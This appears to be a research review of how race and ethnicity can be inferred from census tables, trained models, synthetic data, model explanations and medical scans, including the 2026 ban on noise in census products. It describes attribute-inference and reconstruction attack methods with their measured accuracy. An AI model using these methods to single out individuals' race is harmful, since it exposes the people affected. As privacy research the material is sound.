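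Neither guesser in the table uses names, although the attacker has them. Abowd and colleagues acknowledge this, but still describe the gap between reconstruction and guessing as a lower bound on the loss of privacy, because an attack on more tables would recover more. That is doubtful for race alone, because BISG would often correctly classify a Hispanic or Asian person with a distinctive surname on a mostly White block. The census tables would therefore add less than the comparison suggests. They would probably add more for Black residents, whose surnames are less informative.

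Ruggles and Van Riper doubt that anyone would use census tables to recover facts that voter rolls or property records often contain. However, only some states record voters' race, and the US government used census tables to help locate Japanese Americans for internment in the Second World War. Abowd and colleagues say they chose race and ethnicity only as an illustration. Other census tables could also reveal whether someone is in a same-sex marriage or has an adopted child.

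### Differential privacy in the 2020 census

After deciding that the 2010 protections were inadequate, the bureau considered withholding more figures, swapping more households or adding noise under differential privacy. Abowd and colleagues tested all three on the 2010 data.

Withholding small counts under rules adapted from the 1980 census would have removed up to 88% of the block-level redistricting tables. The Census Bureau ruled this out because states need those tables to draw electoral districts of equal population. Swapping 5% of households barely helped, since an attacker with census-quality data would still have been right in 97% of inferences about people in the vulnerable group. Swapping half of all households lowered that to 78%, but it made most of the statistics far less accurate than differential privacy did.

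With the noise the bureau chose for 2020, the figure fell to 22%, close to the 20% expected from guessing in proportion to the block's make-up. The noise removed nearly all of the advantage an attacker gained from a person's own record but did not affect Francis's guess based on the neighbours, as differential privacy intends.

Ted's block shows why the arithmetic fails once noise is added. Suppose the noise changed the White average from 30 to 33 and the Asian average from 32 to 29. The equations would then give a White resident aged 49 and an Asian resident aged 41. An attacker whose marketing list shows residents aged 43 and 47 would match each to the nearest age and get both races wrong.

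Adding noise makes statistics for small places less accurate. When Francis compared the noisy and swapped versions of the 2010 tables, most of the counts he checked differed by less than 10. On the smallest blocks, the differences had a standard deviation of 2.8, which is large for a block with only eight residents. On blocks with fewer than ten residents, only 8% of the records behind the noisy tables matched a real resident's answers, compared with 74% under the 2010 swapping. Ruggles and Van Riper warned that such errors would make the census much less useful for social, economic and health research.

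Swapping distorted the tables too, though less visibly. As Ted points out, it mostly moved households that differed from their neighbours, which made neighbourhoods look more homogeneous than they were. Users could not correct for this because the bureau kept the details of the swapping secret.

### The 2026 ban on noise

On 4 June 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce reversed this policy with an order titled *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26). The order bans the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which the department oversees, from using "noise infusion" in any statistical product. They must prefer coarsening (publishing less detail, for example by rounding counts or merging categories) and use suppression (withholding figures) only as a last resort.

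The government's stated reason is accuracy, and the order makes accurate and objective information a primary objective. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had raised concerns that the statistics were less accurate and trustworthy. Neither document discusses the 2010 attack. The bureau's explanation also classes swapping and synthetic data as noise infusion, so the bureau cannot simply return to its 2010 method.

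Title 13 still applies, because the order cannot override a statute. *Big news on disclosure avoidance*, a June 2026 post on a forum for users of federal data, asks whether coarsening alone can meet the bureau's legal duty. That depends on how much detail the bureau removes. In Ted's block, rounding both averages to the nearest ten would give 30 for each group, and an attacker could no longer tell whether the 43-year-old or the 47-year-old is Asian. But the 2010 block tables already grouped most adults into age bands, and most blocks still had only one solution. If the bureau published similar tables without swapping, the records rebuilt for those blocks would be people's real answers.

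Ted argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that future releases will be either useless or unsafe. Exact figures make the attacker's equations much easier to solve, and the bureau had chosen differential privacy because, of the methods that stopped the attack, it preserved the most useful detail. Ted also speculates, without giving evidence, that the motive for the ban may be to help political operatives draw favourable electoral districts. APDU, an association of data users, in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), likewise predicts less privacy, less usable data or both.

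Other critics object to how the department made the decision. Mather (2026) notes that for decades statistical agencies largely chose their own methods for each product. The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) reports complaints that the order bypassed the public consultation and expert review that usually precede such a change. The Data Foundation, a research organisation, sees the order as a policy choice about acceptable risk but stresses that officials need honest evidence about what each method can achieve.

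As of 17 August 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau was still working out how to comply with the order. It plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to finish changing the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey, by 2029. Tables it has already published, including those from the 2020 census, will not change. Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that Bureau leaders told a statistics conference on 2 August that they were not discontinuing any data products. However, APDU reported in August that the order had delayed the American Community Survey indefinitely.

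The bureau expects coarsening and suppression to reduce detail most for small areas and small population groups. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) points out that noise had allowed the bureau to publish more data about such places and groups. For race, coarsening could mean merging some of the 63 categories or publishing them only for areas larger than a block. Under the suppression rules of the 1970 census, according to Abowd, the bureau broke down a table by race only if every race category shown had at least five people. If a place had three American Indian residents, the bureau could not publish a table showing their ages separately. This would make them harder to identify, but a tribal government or health agency would also lose figures it might need to serve them.

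## Inferring a training record's race or ethnicity from a released model

The census attack worked because the Census Bureau published exact counts, which an outsider could treat as equations. When queried, a trained model returns only a prediction, such as an operation, a dose or a probability, and the attacker has to work backwards from these outputs to the missing attribute. Researchers have published attacks of this kind since 2014, but have found it much harder to show that any of them reveals more than imputation would.

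### Trying each possible value

Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues described the first such attack in 2014, on a model that predicts a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the attacker combined the predicted dose with background facts about the patient to infer genetic markers. Race was not the target, but the procedure works for any attribute with few possible values.

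As in Dana's case, the attacker fills in each possible value of the missing attribute, queries the model, and scores the value by how well the model's answer fits the outcome he already knows, such as gallbladder removal. To get the score, Fredrikson and colleagues multiplied the value's frequency in the population by how often the model gives that answer for people with the known outcome.

In 2018 Samuel Yeom and colleagues replaced the second number with a membership test. Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, so the test checks whether the model's confidence in the known outcome exceeds a threshold. The attacker then picks the most common of the values that pass.

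Both methods use the overall share of each value and ignore what the record's other fields imply about it. Jayaraman and Evans wrote two variants that drop the membership test and use the model's confidence directly. In the table, P(t) is the share of the population with value t, and C(t) is the model's confidence in the known outcome when the record contains t.

| Attack | Score for each candidate value t |
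|---|---|
| Fredrikson and colleagues | P(t) × the probability of the model's answer for t, given the known outcome |
| Yeom and colleagues | P(t) if the completed record passes the membership test, otherwise 0 |
| Confidence alone | C(t) |
| Weighted confidence | P(t given the other fields) × C(t) |

Suppose the model's confidence that Dana had her gallbladder removed is 30% when her record lists her as Hispanic and 20% when it does not. An attacker who uses confidence alone concludes that she is Hispanic. If he also multiplies each confidence by that group's overall share of the Texas data, he gets 0.28 × 0.30 = 0.084 for Hispanic and 0.72 × 0.20 = 0.144 for non-Hispanic, and concludes that she is not Hispanic. If he knows that seven in ten women like Dana at her hospital are Hispanic and uses those shares instead, he gets 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 and 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, and concludes that she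 is Hispanic, although the model's outputs are the same in all three cases.

Shagufta Mehnaz and colleagues (2022) left out population shares and used the model's predictions as well as its confidence. If only one version of the record leads the model to predict the operation the patient had, the attacker picks the value in that version. If several do, he picks the value in the one with the highest confidence. If none does, he picks the value in the version where the model is least confident of its wrong answer.

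Fredrikson and colleagues concluded that the warfarin model endangered its patients' privacy, because the attack beat a guess based on how common each genetic marker is. Francis and Wagner (2025) point out in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* that this comparison was too weak. Fredrikson's team had also run the attack on patients outside the training set, and with those patients as the baseline, the gain falls from 22% to 3%. Most of the attack's success therefore came from a pattern that also held for people who were not in the training set. Francis and Wagner credit Yeom's team with the first deliberate use of such a baseline.

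### Black-box attacks compared with imputation

Jayaraman and Evans asked whether the published attacks beat an attacker who has no model. They trained one neural network on 50,000 of the Texas hospital records to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had, and another on 50,000 of the census records to predict whether a person earned more than $90,000 a year. The Texas network was right about 61% of its training patients but only 46% of other patients. It had clearly fitted its training records more closely than new ones, so there should have been memorised information for an attack to exploit.

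The table shows how often each black-box method inferred the right value. Race had seven possible values in the census data, and ethnicity had two in the Texas data.

| Method | Race, census data | Ethnicity, Texas data |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common value | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Imputation, without the model | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Yeom and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Mehnaz and colleagues | 0.06 | 0.60 |
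| Confidence alone | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Weighted confidence | 0.83 | 0.74 |

Three of the four attacks did worse than guessing the most common value for everyone. The two that ignore population shares were right about race only 6% of the time, which is worse than picking at random from seven values, presumably because they often assigned rare values to White people. Weighted confidence did best, but it starts from the imputation's probabilities and improved on them by only one or two percentage points.

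Accuracy mostly reflects easy guesses of "White" or "non-Hispanic", so the researchers used each attack to search for records with one minority value. They blanked the attribute in 10,000 of the training records and had the attacker fill in "Hispanic" or "Asian" in every record, rank the records by score and flag the top 100. Picking at random would give a PPV of about 0.28 for Hispanic patients and 0.06 for Asian people.

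The model's confidence alone gave PPVs of 0.28 and 0.05, too low to be useful here. Adding it to imputation helped little. On the Texas data, an attacker with 5,000 complete records reached a PPV of 0.62 by imputation alone and at most 0.60 when he added black-box queries. One combined attack weighed the two signals with a decision tree, a simple classifier built from yes-or-no thresholds. The trained tree relied almost entirely on the imputation.

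Black-box access was more useful to attackers with little data. On the Texas data, it raised the PPV from 0.39 to as much as 0.47 for attackers with 500 records, and from 0.24 to as much as 0.35 for those with 50. But most such gains across the experiments were within the variation between runs, and a PPV of 0.35 is not far above that of random picking.

### Reading the model's neurons

Jayaraman and Evans designed an attack for a white-box attacker, who can see inside the network. It relies on individual neurons, the units that compute the network's internal activations. The attacker takes his own records of patients whose ethnicity he knows, changes each non-Hispanic entry to Hispanic, and runs all the records through the network. Every record now lists the patient as Hispanic, though only some of the patients are.

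The attacker then looks for neurons that are more active for true entries than for false ones, and keeps the ten with the strongest correlation. He fills in "Hispanic" for each of the 10,000 target patients and ranks them by a weighted average of those ten activations. The correlations were modest. On the Texas data, the best neuron reached 0.39 and each of the top ten averaged more than 0.27.

The next table gives the PPV among the 100 highest-ranked people, by the number of complete records the attacker had. In the combined attack, the attacker multiplies the white-box score by the probability from imputation.

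| Target and method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic patients: imputation | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Hispanic patients: white-box | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Hispanic patients: combined | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Asian people: imputation | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Asian people: white-box | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Asian people: combined | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

With 5,000 records, the attacker gained nothing from the model. A different way of combining the two signals reached 0.64 for Hispanic patients, but the difference from 0.62 is smaller than the variation between runs. With 500 records or fewer, white-box access helped a great deal. An attacker with the model and 500 patient records did as well as one with 5,000 records and no model.

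The model also helped an attacker whose records came from unrepresentative hospitals. When the researchers gave the attacker 5,000 records from the 266 Texas hospitals with the fewest patients, where only about one patient in five was Hispanic, imputation reached a PPV of 0.44 and the combined attack reached 0.52.

The largest gains in the table probably overstate what the model adds. For Asian people, imputation did much worse with 500 records (0.25) than with 50 (0.55). An attacker with 500 records could do better by using only 50 of them, so 0.55 is a fairer baseline than 0.25. The white-box attack's score of 0.82 is still higher than that baseline, but by 0.27 instead of 0.57.

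A PPV of 0.62 means that 38 of every 100 people the attacker flags as Hispanic are not Hispanic. At 0.52, 48 are not. That may be good enough for a firm choosing whom to send an advertisement, but it is weak evidence about Dana.

An attacker who holds Dana's hospital record with only the ethnicity missing may well know her name and address too, but Jayaraman and Evans did not use names in the imputation. BISG reached a PPV of 0.87 for Hispanic mortgage applicants and did so for a much larger share of them. The white-box attack is therefore most relevant when an attacker has detailed records without names, or when names reveal little about the group.

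The model exposed some patients more than these averages suggest. In each run, about 76 of the 10,000 Texas patients had a high white-box score even though imputation gave them less than a 30% chance of being Hispanic. About 39 of the 76 were Hispanic. Someone without the model would have put these 39 in the majority group. The model made it possible to pick them out, though only along with a similar number of patients who were not Hispanic.

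### Why deleting records and adding noise barely helped

Jayaraman and Evans deleted those 39 patients' records and retrained the network, which should have protected the patients if the network had memorised them. With 500 records, the white-box PPV went from 0.52 to 0.54 and the combined PPV from 0.62 to 0.58, both within the normal variation. About 23 of the 39 patients were still exposed, even though their records were no longer in the training data, and about 11 previously unexposed patients became exposed.

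The model had evidently learned how Hispanic patients in Texas differ from others, and could apply that to anyone. The other 16 patients became harder to identify. Memorisation might explain some of those cases, but 11 patients were newly exposed, which suggests that retraining a network from a new random start also slightly changes the distinctions it learns.

The researchers also retrained the networks with differential privacy (ε = 1), which adds noise during training. This cut the Texas network's accuracy on new patients from 46% to 30%, but the white-box PPV fell only from 0.52 to 0.48 with 500 records and from 0.47 to 0.46 with 50. For Asian people in the census data, the attack worked slightly better with the noise than without it. If anything, the noise strengthened the link between certain neurons and race, raising the average correlation of the top ten from 0.29 to 0.38.

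Differential privacy limits how much the model can depend on any one record. About 14,000 of the 50,000 Texas training patients were Hispanic. If Dana withdraws her record, the network can still learn from the other Hispanic patients' records which ages, diagnoses and charges go with being Hispanic. Differential privacy doesn't remove that association, and a hospital could remove it only by making the model less informative about Hispanic patients in general.

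People outside the training set were exposed to nearly the same degree. In the Texas data, the white-box PPV was 0.49 for training patients and 0.48 for others. In the census data, it was 0.88 for people in the training set and 0.89 for others. But these networks were trained with differential privacy, which limits how far the two figures can differ, so the deletion test is better evidence for ordinary networks.

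These results depend on how one measures an attacker's advantage. Yeom's team defined it as the difference in accuracy between people inside and outside the training set, and proved that differential privacy limits it. The white-box attack on the Texas patients had an advantage of 0.01 by that definition, using PPV. Jayaraman and Evans instead measured the gain over imputation, which was 0.22 for an attacker with 50 records. Yeom's definition measures the harm to Dana from contributing her record, while the gain over imputation measures the harm from releasing the model at all. Whether the second harm is a breach of privacy is disputed separately.

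Adding noise in training also does not hide what a single answer reveals about the person it concerns. Jin and colleagues give the example of a health app that recommends insulin. Someone who sees the recommendation on a user's screen and knows the user's age and height can narrow down the user's body mass index, even if the user is not in the training set. If a model's recommendation depended strongly on ethnicity, an onlooker could narrow down the user's ethnicity in the same way.

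### Tests since 2022

In *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) defend black-box attacks. They argue that Jayaraman and Evans compared these attacks with imputation by an unrealistically well-informed attacker, because outsiders rarely have records that match a company's private data. They call imputation from perfectly matched records "ideal" and from mismatched records "practical".

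On Adult, a widely used extract of 1994 US census data, two black-box attacks from Mehnaz's earlier work inferred the sensitive attribute with about 70% accuracy, compared with 74% for ideal imputation and 65% for practical imputation. In another test, the researchers varied how common the attribute was in the attacker's own records. When 10% or 20% of those records had the attribute, compared with 52% of the training data, imputation did worse than the black-box attacks even with 5,000 records.

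Kabir and colleagues also found large differences between groups that averages hide. Their attacker can find the most exposed groups without knowing anyone's true attribute, by changing one field, such as marital status, in every record and measuring how much the model's confidence shifts. The shift is larger, and the attack more accurate, in groups where marital status is closely tied to the outcome. Targeting only the most exposed occupations in the Adult data, about a tenth of the records, raised the attacker's accuracy from 70% to 82%. Choosing records by several fields at once, including race, raised it to 87%, compared with 78% for ideal imputation.

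This qualifies the earlier finding, because black-box queries can help an attacker whose own data is a poor match, and can help a lot for some groups. But the study inferred marital status and sex in its main tests and used race only to sort people into groups, so it doesn't show how well the method would recover race. In the larger census and hospital datasets, the researchers also chose samples in which the link between attribute and outcome differed sharply between groups, so the differences there show what is possible but may not be typical.

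Kabir and colleagues trace the risk to the correlation between the attribute and the outcome within a group. That pattern would also apply to group members outside the training set, so the study does not show that the attacks depend on anyone's own record.

One way to rule out imputation is to replace the sensitive attribute with random values before the test, as *DeSIA* (2025), a paper on attacks against published statistics, does. If a coin toss decides whether each patient's record lists her as Hispanic, her hospital and insurer no longer offer any clue, and imputation is right half the time. Any accuracy above that must come from the individual records. The test isolates memorisation, but it can't show how much a real release adds to a guess about a real person, because real ethnicity is related to details such as hospital and insurer.

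### Synthetic data

An organisation may release synthetic data instead of a model. These are artificial records that a model generates to resemble the real ones. Although no row belongs to a real person, an attacker can look for rows that match what he knows about Dana and read the ethnicity recorded in them.

*Neighborhood Watch* (2026) tests whether synthetic data reveals more than general knowledge of the population does by training two simple classifiers. Each infers a missing attribute from the five most similar records, one using the synthetic data and the other using a separate dataset. The synthetic data reveals more if the classifier using it is more accurate.

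*SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) is the largest comparison so far. The researchers ran 14 attacks on 13 methods of producing a release, and tested for memorisation by attacking people inside and outside the training data. The next table shows how well the attacks inferred whether a person's income was high or low when the attacker knew all the person's other attributes. The scoring gives rare values more weight, so guessing the same answer for everyone scores 50.

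| Method of release | In the training data | Outside it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting records with rare combinations (cell suppression) | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| Swapping values between records | 81.4 | 68.3 | 13.1 |
| Synthetic data from a diffusion model | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Synthetic data from Synthpop, a statistical tool | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| Synthetic data with differential privacy (MST, ε = 1) | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 |

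Diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, and Synthpop exposed people outside the training data about equally. The diffusion model exposed the people it was trained on more than it exposed outsiders. It was the only one of the eleven kinds of synthetic data generator in this test with a clear difference between the two groups. Cell suppression and swapping showed similar or larger differences because they release real records, some of them unchanged.

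For most synthetic data, the result agrees with Jayaraman and Evans that a successful attacker is mostly exploiting population patterns. In the exceptions, some of the risk comes from being in the training data, and a person could have avoided that part by staying out. The table also comes from a training set of only 1,000 people, and in a separate test on health data, attacks on the diffusion model became much less accurate as the number of people grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

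Golob and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew each person's race and measured how well the attacker could recover their other attributes, so they did not test the inference of race. With the diffusion model, the attacker's score was seven times as high for American Indian and Alaska Native people as for White people (8.4 against 1.2), presumably because the synthetic data contained few records like theirs and each could be linked to a particular person. With cell suppression, the order was reversed (4.1 against 29.8) because that method had deleted many of the rarer records. The exact ratios are uncertain because only about 110 of the 10,000 people in this test were American Indian or Alaska Native.

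### Explanations as a source of clues

Companies increasingly attach an explanation to a model's answer. A common kind scores each input field by how much it pushed the answer up or down. SHAP, a popular method, calculates these scores with a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players.

Vasisht Duddu and Antoine Boutet showed that an attacker can infer sensitive attributes from the scores in a model's explanations. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Dara and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The attacker collects explanations for people whose sensitive attribute he knows, and trains a classifier to infer the attribute from the scores. He then applies it to the explanation for someone whose attribute he does not know. He does not need the model's weights or the person's other details.

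If ethnicity is an input to the model, the explanation may reveal it almost directly. Suppose the hospital's model predicts gallbladder removal more often for Hispanic patients. The explanation of Dana's prediction might then list ethnicity as a factor that raised it, and anyone who saw the explanation could infer that she is recorded as Hispanic.

Duddu and Boutet's attack also worked on models that had never used the sensitive attribute. The scores then reflect proxies, such as the hospital and the insurer. An explanation computed only from those fields can't contain more information about Dana's own ethnicity than the fields do, so it can harm her if the attacker sees it but not her record. An attacker who already has her record could learn from the explanations how the fields relate to ethnicity, but with enough data of his own he could learn that by imputation.

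Attackers can get explanations of a model's predictions in several ways, according to Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*. A service may return an explanation with each prediction. If it doesn't, an attacker can sometimes build one from the predictions. An attacker may also intercept a report that the service wrote for someone else, such as a bank's letter to a customer about a refused loan. Switching off explanations in the public service prevents only some of these attacks.

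Oksuz and colleagues argue that an attack that uses a model's explanations should be compared with one by the same attacker, with the same data and number of queries, but without the explanations. Many studies also change the attack method or the number of queries, so their results can't be used to tell how much the explanations contributed. The evidence is thin, as only four of the 25 studies of explanation attacks that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed tried to recover attributes or whole records. Allana and colleagues tested synthetic training data, differential privacy and added noise separately as defences, and the risk fell by about half at best.

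### Membership in a group's training set

In the earlier example of a health programme for American Indian patients, the attacker only needs to show that Dana's record was in the training set. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, a medication model trained only on patients with a particular illness.

The usual method relies on shadow models, which are copies that the attacker trains on similar data. The attacker knows which records each copy was trained on, and so can learn how a model's outputs differ between training records and new ones. The attacker then looks for the same differences in the real model's outputs.

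How much a membership attack reveals depends on what share of the people tested were in the training set. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, on an image classifier, a standard black-box attack was right 66% of the time about whether an image was in the training set. Suppose an attack on the health programme's model did equally well on members of the training set and outsiders, and that one in 100 people on the attacker's list was a member. Of 10,000 people, it would correctly flag about 66 members and wrongly flag about 3,370 outsiders, so only about 2% of those flagged would be members. Liu and colleagues' improved attack was right 85% of the time, which would raise that figure to only about 5%. The risk is greater for someone the attacker already has good reason to think is a member.

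This attack depends on Dana's own record being in the training data, unlike the white-box attack on the Texas network. She could avoid it by keeping her record out, and differential privacy limits how well it works.

### Inferring the makeup of a training set

Giuseppe Ateniese and colleagues introduced property inference in a 2015 paper, with speech recognisers among their examples. They trained a classifier on the internal parameters of many recognisers and could then tell whether a recogniser had been trained on speakers with an Indian English accent. Accent is an imperfect sign of ethnicity, but an outsider could use this method to learn something about whose voices a company had collected.

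Later attacks only require querying the model. Liu and colleagues train shadow models on datasets with different proportions of a group, send them the same queries, and train a classifier to estimate the proportion from their outputs. The attack worked 89% of the time on one image classifier. Record-level differential privacy does little to prevent it, because removing one person from a training set of 50,000 changes any group's share by at most about 0.002 percentage points.

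The estimated share can improve a guess about an individual. Liu and colleagues used it to choose better-balanced training data for an attribute inference attack on the same image classifier, and the attack's accuracy rose from 50% to 89%, although the attribute was not race. In Dana's case, an attacker could use the share as the prior in the scoring rules. If he assumed that 28% of the hospital's patients were Hispanic, he would conclude that she was not. If he learned from the model that the figure was 70%, he would conclude that she was, and he would conclude the same about a similar patient whose record the hospital had never used.

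## Race and ethnicity in scans, text, voices and model representations

A model can pick up signs of race from the content of X-rays, photographs, voice recordings and social media posts, even if its developers trained it for another purpose and never gave it anyone's race. These data have no race field for an attacker to fill in, unlike the patient records in the attacks on the Texas hospital model.

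### How a model comes to encode race

A neural network turns a photo into a representation, which is a list of numbers (often several hundred), and computes its answer from that list. A network trained to tell men from women in photos of faces has to measure features such as the jaw, the brow and the hairline. Some of these measurements also differ on average between racial groups, so the representation can contain information about race that the task does not require.

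An attacker can extract this information with a probe, a small classifier that takes the representation as its input. He runs photos of people whose race he knows through the network and trains the probe to predict race from the resulting representations. He can then use the probe to predict another person's race from their representation, without seeing their photo. The neuron attack on the hospital records was similar, except that ethnicity was one of the hospital model's inputs.

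Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, ran this attack on a small network they had trained to recognise gender. They used UTKFace, a collection of more than 23,000 face photos, which they shrank to 50 by 50 pixels. Gender and race were almost unrelated in the collection, so information about race would not have helped the network recognise gender. The network was right about gender for 90.4% of the test photos, and the probe was right about race for 62.2%, compared with 42.5% for always guessing the most common race.

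The researchers then retrained the network on faces of a single race and tested it on White, Black, Asian and Indian faces. The probe was still right 61% to 62% of the time, whichever race the network was trained on. The network had learned general ways of describing faces, and the attacker used their own labelled photos to link those descriptions to race, so keeping one's photo out of the network's training set would have given no protection.

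This matters most when someone shares a representation to keep the photo private. Some systems compute the representation on a user's phone and send only that to a company's server. An attacker who already has the photo gains less, because the representation can't contain more information about race than the photo does. But the representation can still save work for an attacker with few labelled photos. Song and Shmatikov reused the gender network's early layers to build a race classifier from a dataset 2% as large as the original training set. Their classifier was 4.7 percentage points more accurate than one trained from scratch on the same photos.

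Song and Shmatikov also tried to censor the representation in two ways. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict race from the representation, while the first is trained to make those predictions fail. The other method, based on information theory, penalises the network for keeping information about race and about the photo in general. Song and Shmatikov then tested a "de-censoring" attack, in which the attacker trains a separate network to recognise race and learns to convert the censored representation into the kind that network produces.

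| Representation | Gender accuracy | Race accuracy, probe | Race accuracy after de-censoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored | 90.4% | 62.2% | not needed |
| Adversarial training | 90.2% | 53.3% | 59.4% |
| Information-theoretic censoring | 88.2% | 53.3% | 54.3% |

De-censoring undid about two-thirds of the protection that adversarial training had provided. Strengthening that censoring did not improve protection, and on these photos it made race easier to infer. The information-theoretic method was more resistant. Even after de-censoring, it removed about 40% of the probe's advantage over guessing, though it lowered gender accuracy by two points. Both methods need examples of every group they are meant to hide, so neither could have protected people whose race was missing from the training photos.

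### Race in X-rays and other scans

Radiologists have generally assumed that nobody could tell a person's race from an X-ray. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) tested three board-certified radiologists on 480 chest X-rays, balanced by sex, age and race. The results suggest that radiologists can't read race directly from the images.

Neural networks can predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to do this in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, using large collections of chest X-rays from Boston (MIMIC-CXR), Stanford (CheXpert) and Emory University in Atlanta, along with smaller sets of other scans. They left out Hispanic patients because the hospitals recorded Hispanic origin in different ways, and Native American patients because there were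 too few.

They measured success by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of a group than to a randomly chosen person outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table shows the AUC for Black patients.

| Scans used for training | Patients | Same collection | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
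| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 53,073 | 0.98 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert | 65,400 | 0.98 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Chest X-rays, Emory | 90,518 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Chest CT scans | 512 | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 997 | 0.91 | not tested |
| Mammograms | 27,160 | 0.81 | not tested |

PPV depends partly on how common the group is, so a classifier with a high AUC can still have a low PPV. A classifier that finds 90% of Black patients and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would have an AUC of about 0.98 under standard assumptions. At Emory, where about half the patients of known race were Black, 95% of the people it flagged would be Black, compared with only 56% in CheXpert, where the share was about 7%.

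Gichoya and colleagues predicted race from other facts about the patients to see what an attacker could infer without the image. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnosis and body size together reached 0.65 at Emory, while the images gave more than 0.95, so the scan adds a great deal to those parts of the medical record. The researchers did not compare the scans with BISG, but a scan would probably add most about Black patients, whom BISG often misses.

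The networks could also recognise race in badly degraded images. The AUC stayed above 0.95 when the researchers reduced the X-rays to 160 by 160 pixels, and it was still better than chance at 4 by 4. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. Darkening the brightest areas to hide differences in bone density left it at 0.96 for Black patients in the Boston images. The network still recognised race well when the researchers filtered out everything except fine texture, although the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the result was an X-ray.

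No single part of the image accounted for the result. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, gives figures for networks that distinguish White patients from others. Removing any one-ninth of the image left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. Networks given only one-ninth of the image had an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88 when it came from the top, but between 0.60 and 0.75 when it came from the bottom.

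### What the networks may be detecting

Gichoya and colleagues could not identify the feature that reveals race. They doubted that differences in how hospitals take images were responsible, because the networks could still predict race in images from other hospitals and when trained on images from one machine. But hospitals may share imaging habits that affect racial groups differently, and one machine can take images in several ways. Disease may also play some part. When they trained a network on Boston images with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUC was only 0.75, though a smaller training set might explain some of the drop.

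Several later studies suggest that the way images are taken and processed helps networks recognise race. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether a network could recognise race from the number of pixels of each shade of grey, without knowing where the pixels were. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that it could. They also cite William Lotter's 2024 finding that technical settings, such as the angle of the X-ray, contribute heavily to the recognition of race.

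In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that compares two sets of scans and describes the differences in words. They report that models distinguish racial groups by signs of how the images were taken, not by anatomy. This is weak evidence, because the system's first answer was right only 47% of the time in tests on sets with a known difference.

*An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks predicting race from heart MRI scans relied most on areas outside the heart, such as the fat under the skin, and on image artefacts. The networks still predicted race well after the researchers removed the heart from the images, but did worse on images cropped tightly around it.

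*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest counterexample to the X-ray results. The team trained a network on heart ultrasound videos from 99,909 Stanford patients. At a second hospital, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, the network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.85 but race with an AUC of only 0.63 to 0.71. A simple model that used only patients' other diagnoses separated White patients from others with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as a network trained on the Cedars-Sinai videos.

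Duffy and colleagues then showed that a network can appear to detect race when it is detecting sex. They varied the correlation between sex and race in the training videos. When each racial group had equal numbers of men and women, the AUC for race was 0.57. As the set approached one in which all the White patients were men and all the others were women, the AUC for race rose towards 0.84, the AUC for detecting sex.

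This explanation is convincing for the ultrasound videos but does not account for the X-rays, where age, sex, diagnosis and body size together explained little. An unmeasured difference in how technicians take X-rays could still explain much of that result. An attacker just needs an accurate guess, so the cause matters to him only if it changes from one hospital to another.

### Race in released medical models

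Networks trained to predict race show how much race information images contain, but a hospital that releases a disease detector needs to know how much of it ended up in the detector. Banerjee and colleagues froze a network trained to find disease in the Boston X-rays, then trained a new final layer to predict race from its representation. They did the same with a network trained to recognise when X-rays came from the same patient.

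Sutariya and Petersen repeated the disease-detector test with practices that earlier research had found to reduce racial bias. They used only front or back views and one image per patient. They also randomly rotated and flipped images during training. *Drop the shortcuts* had found that such changes make race harder to detect. Sutariya and Petersen also counted Hispanic patients as a fourth group.

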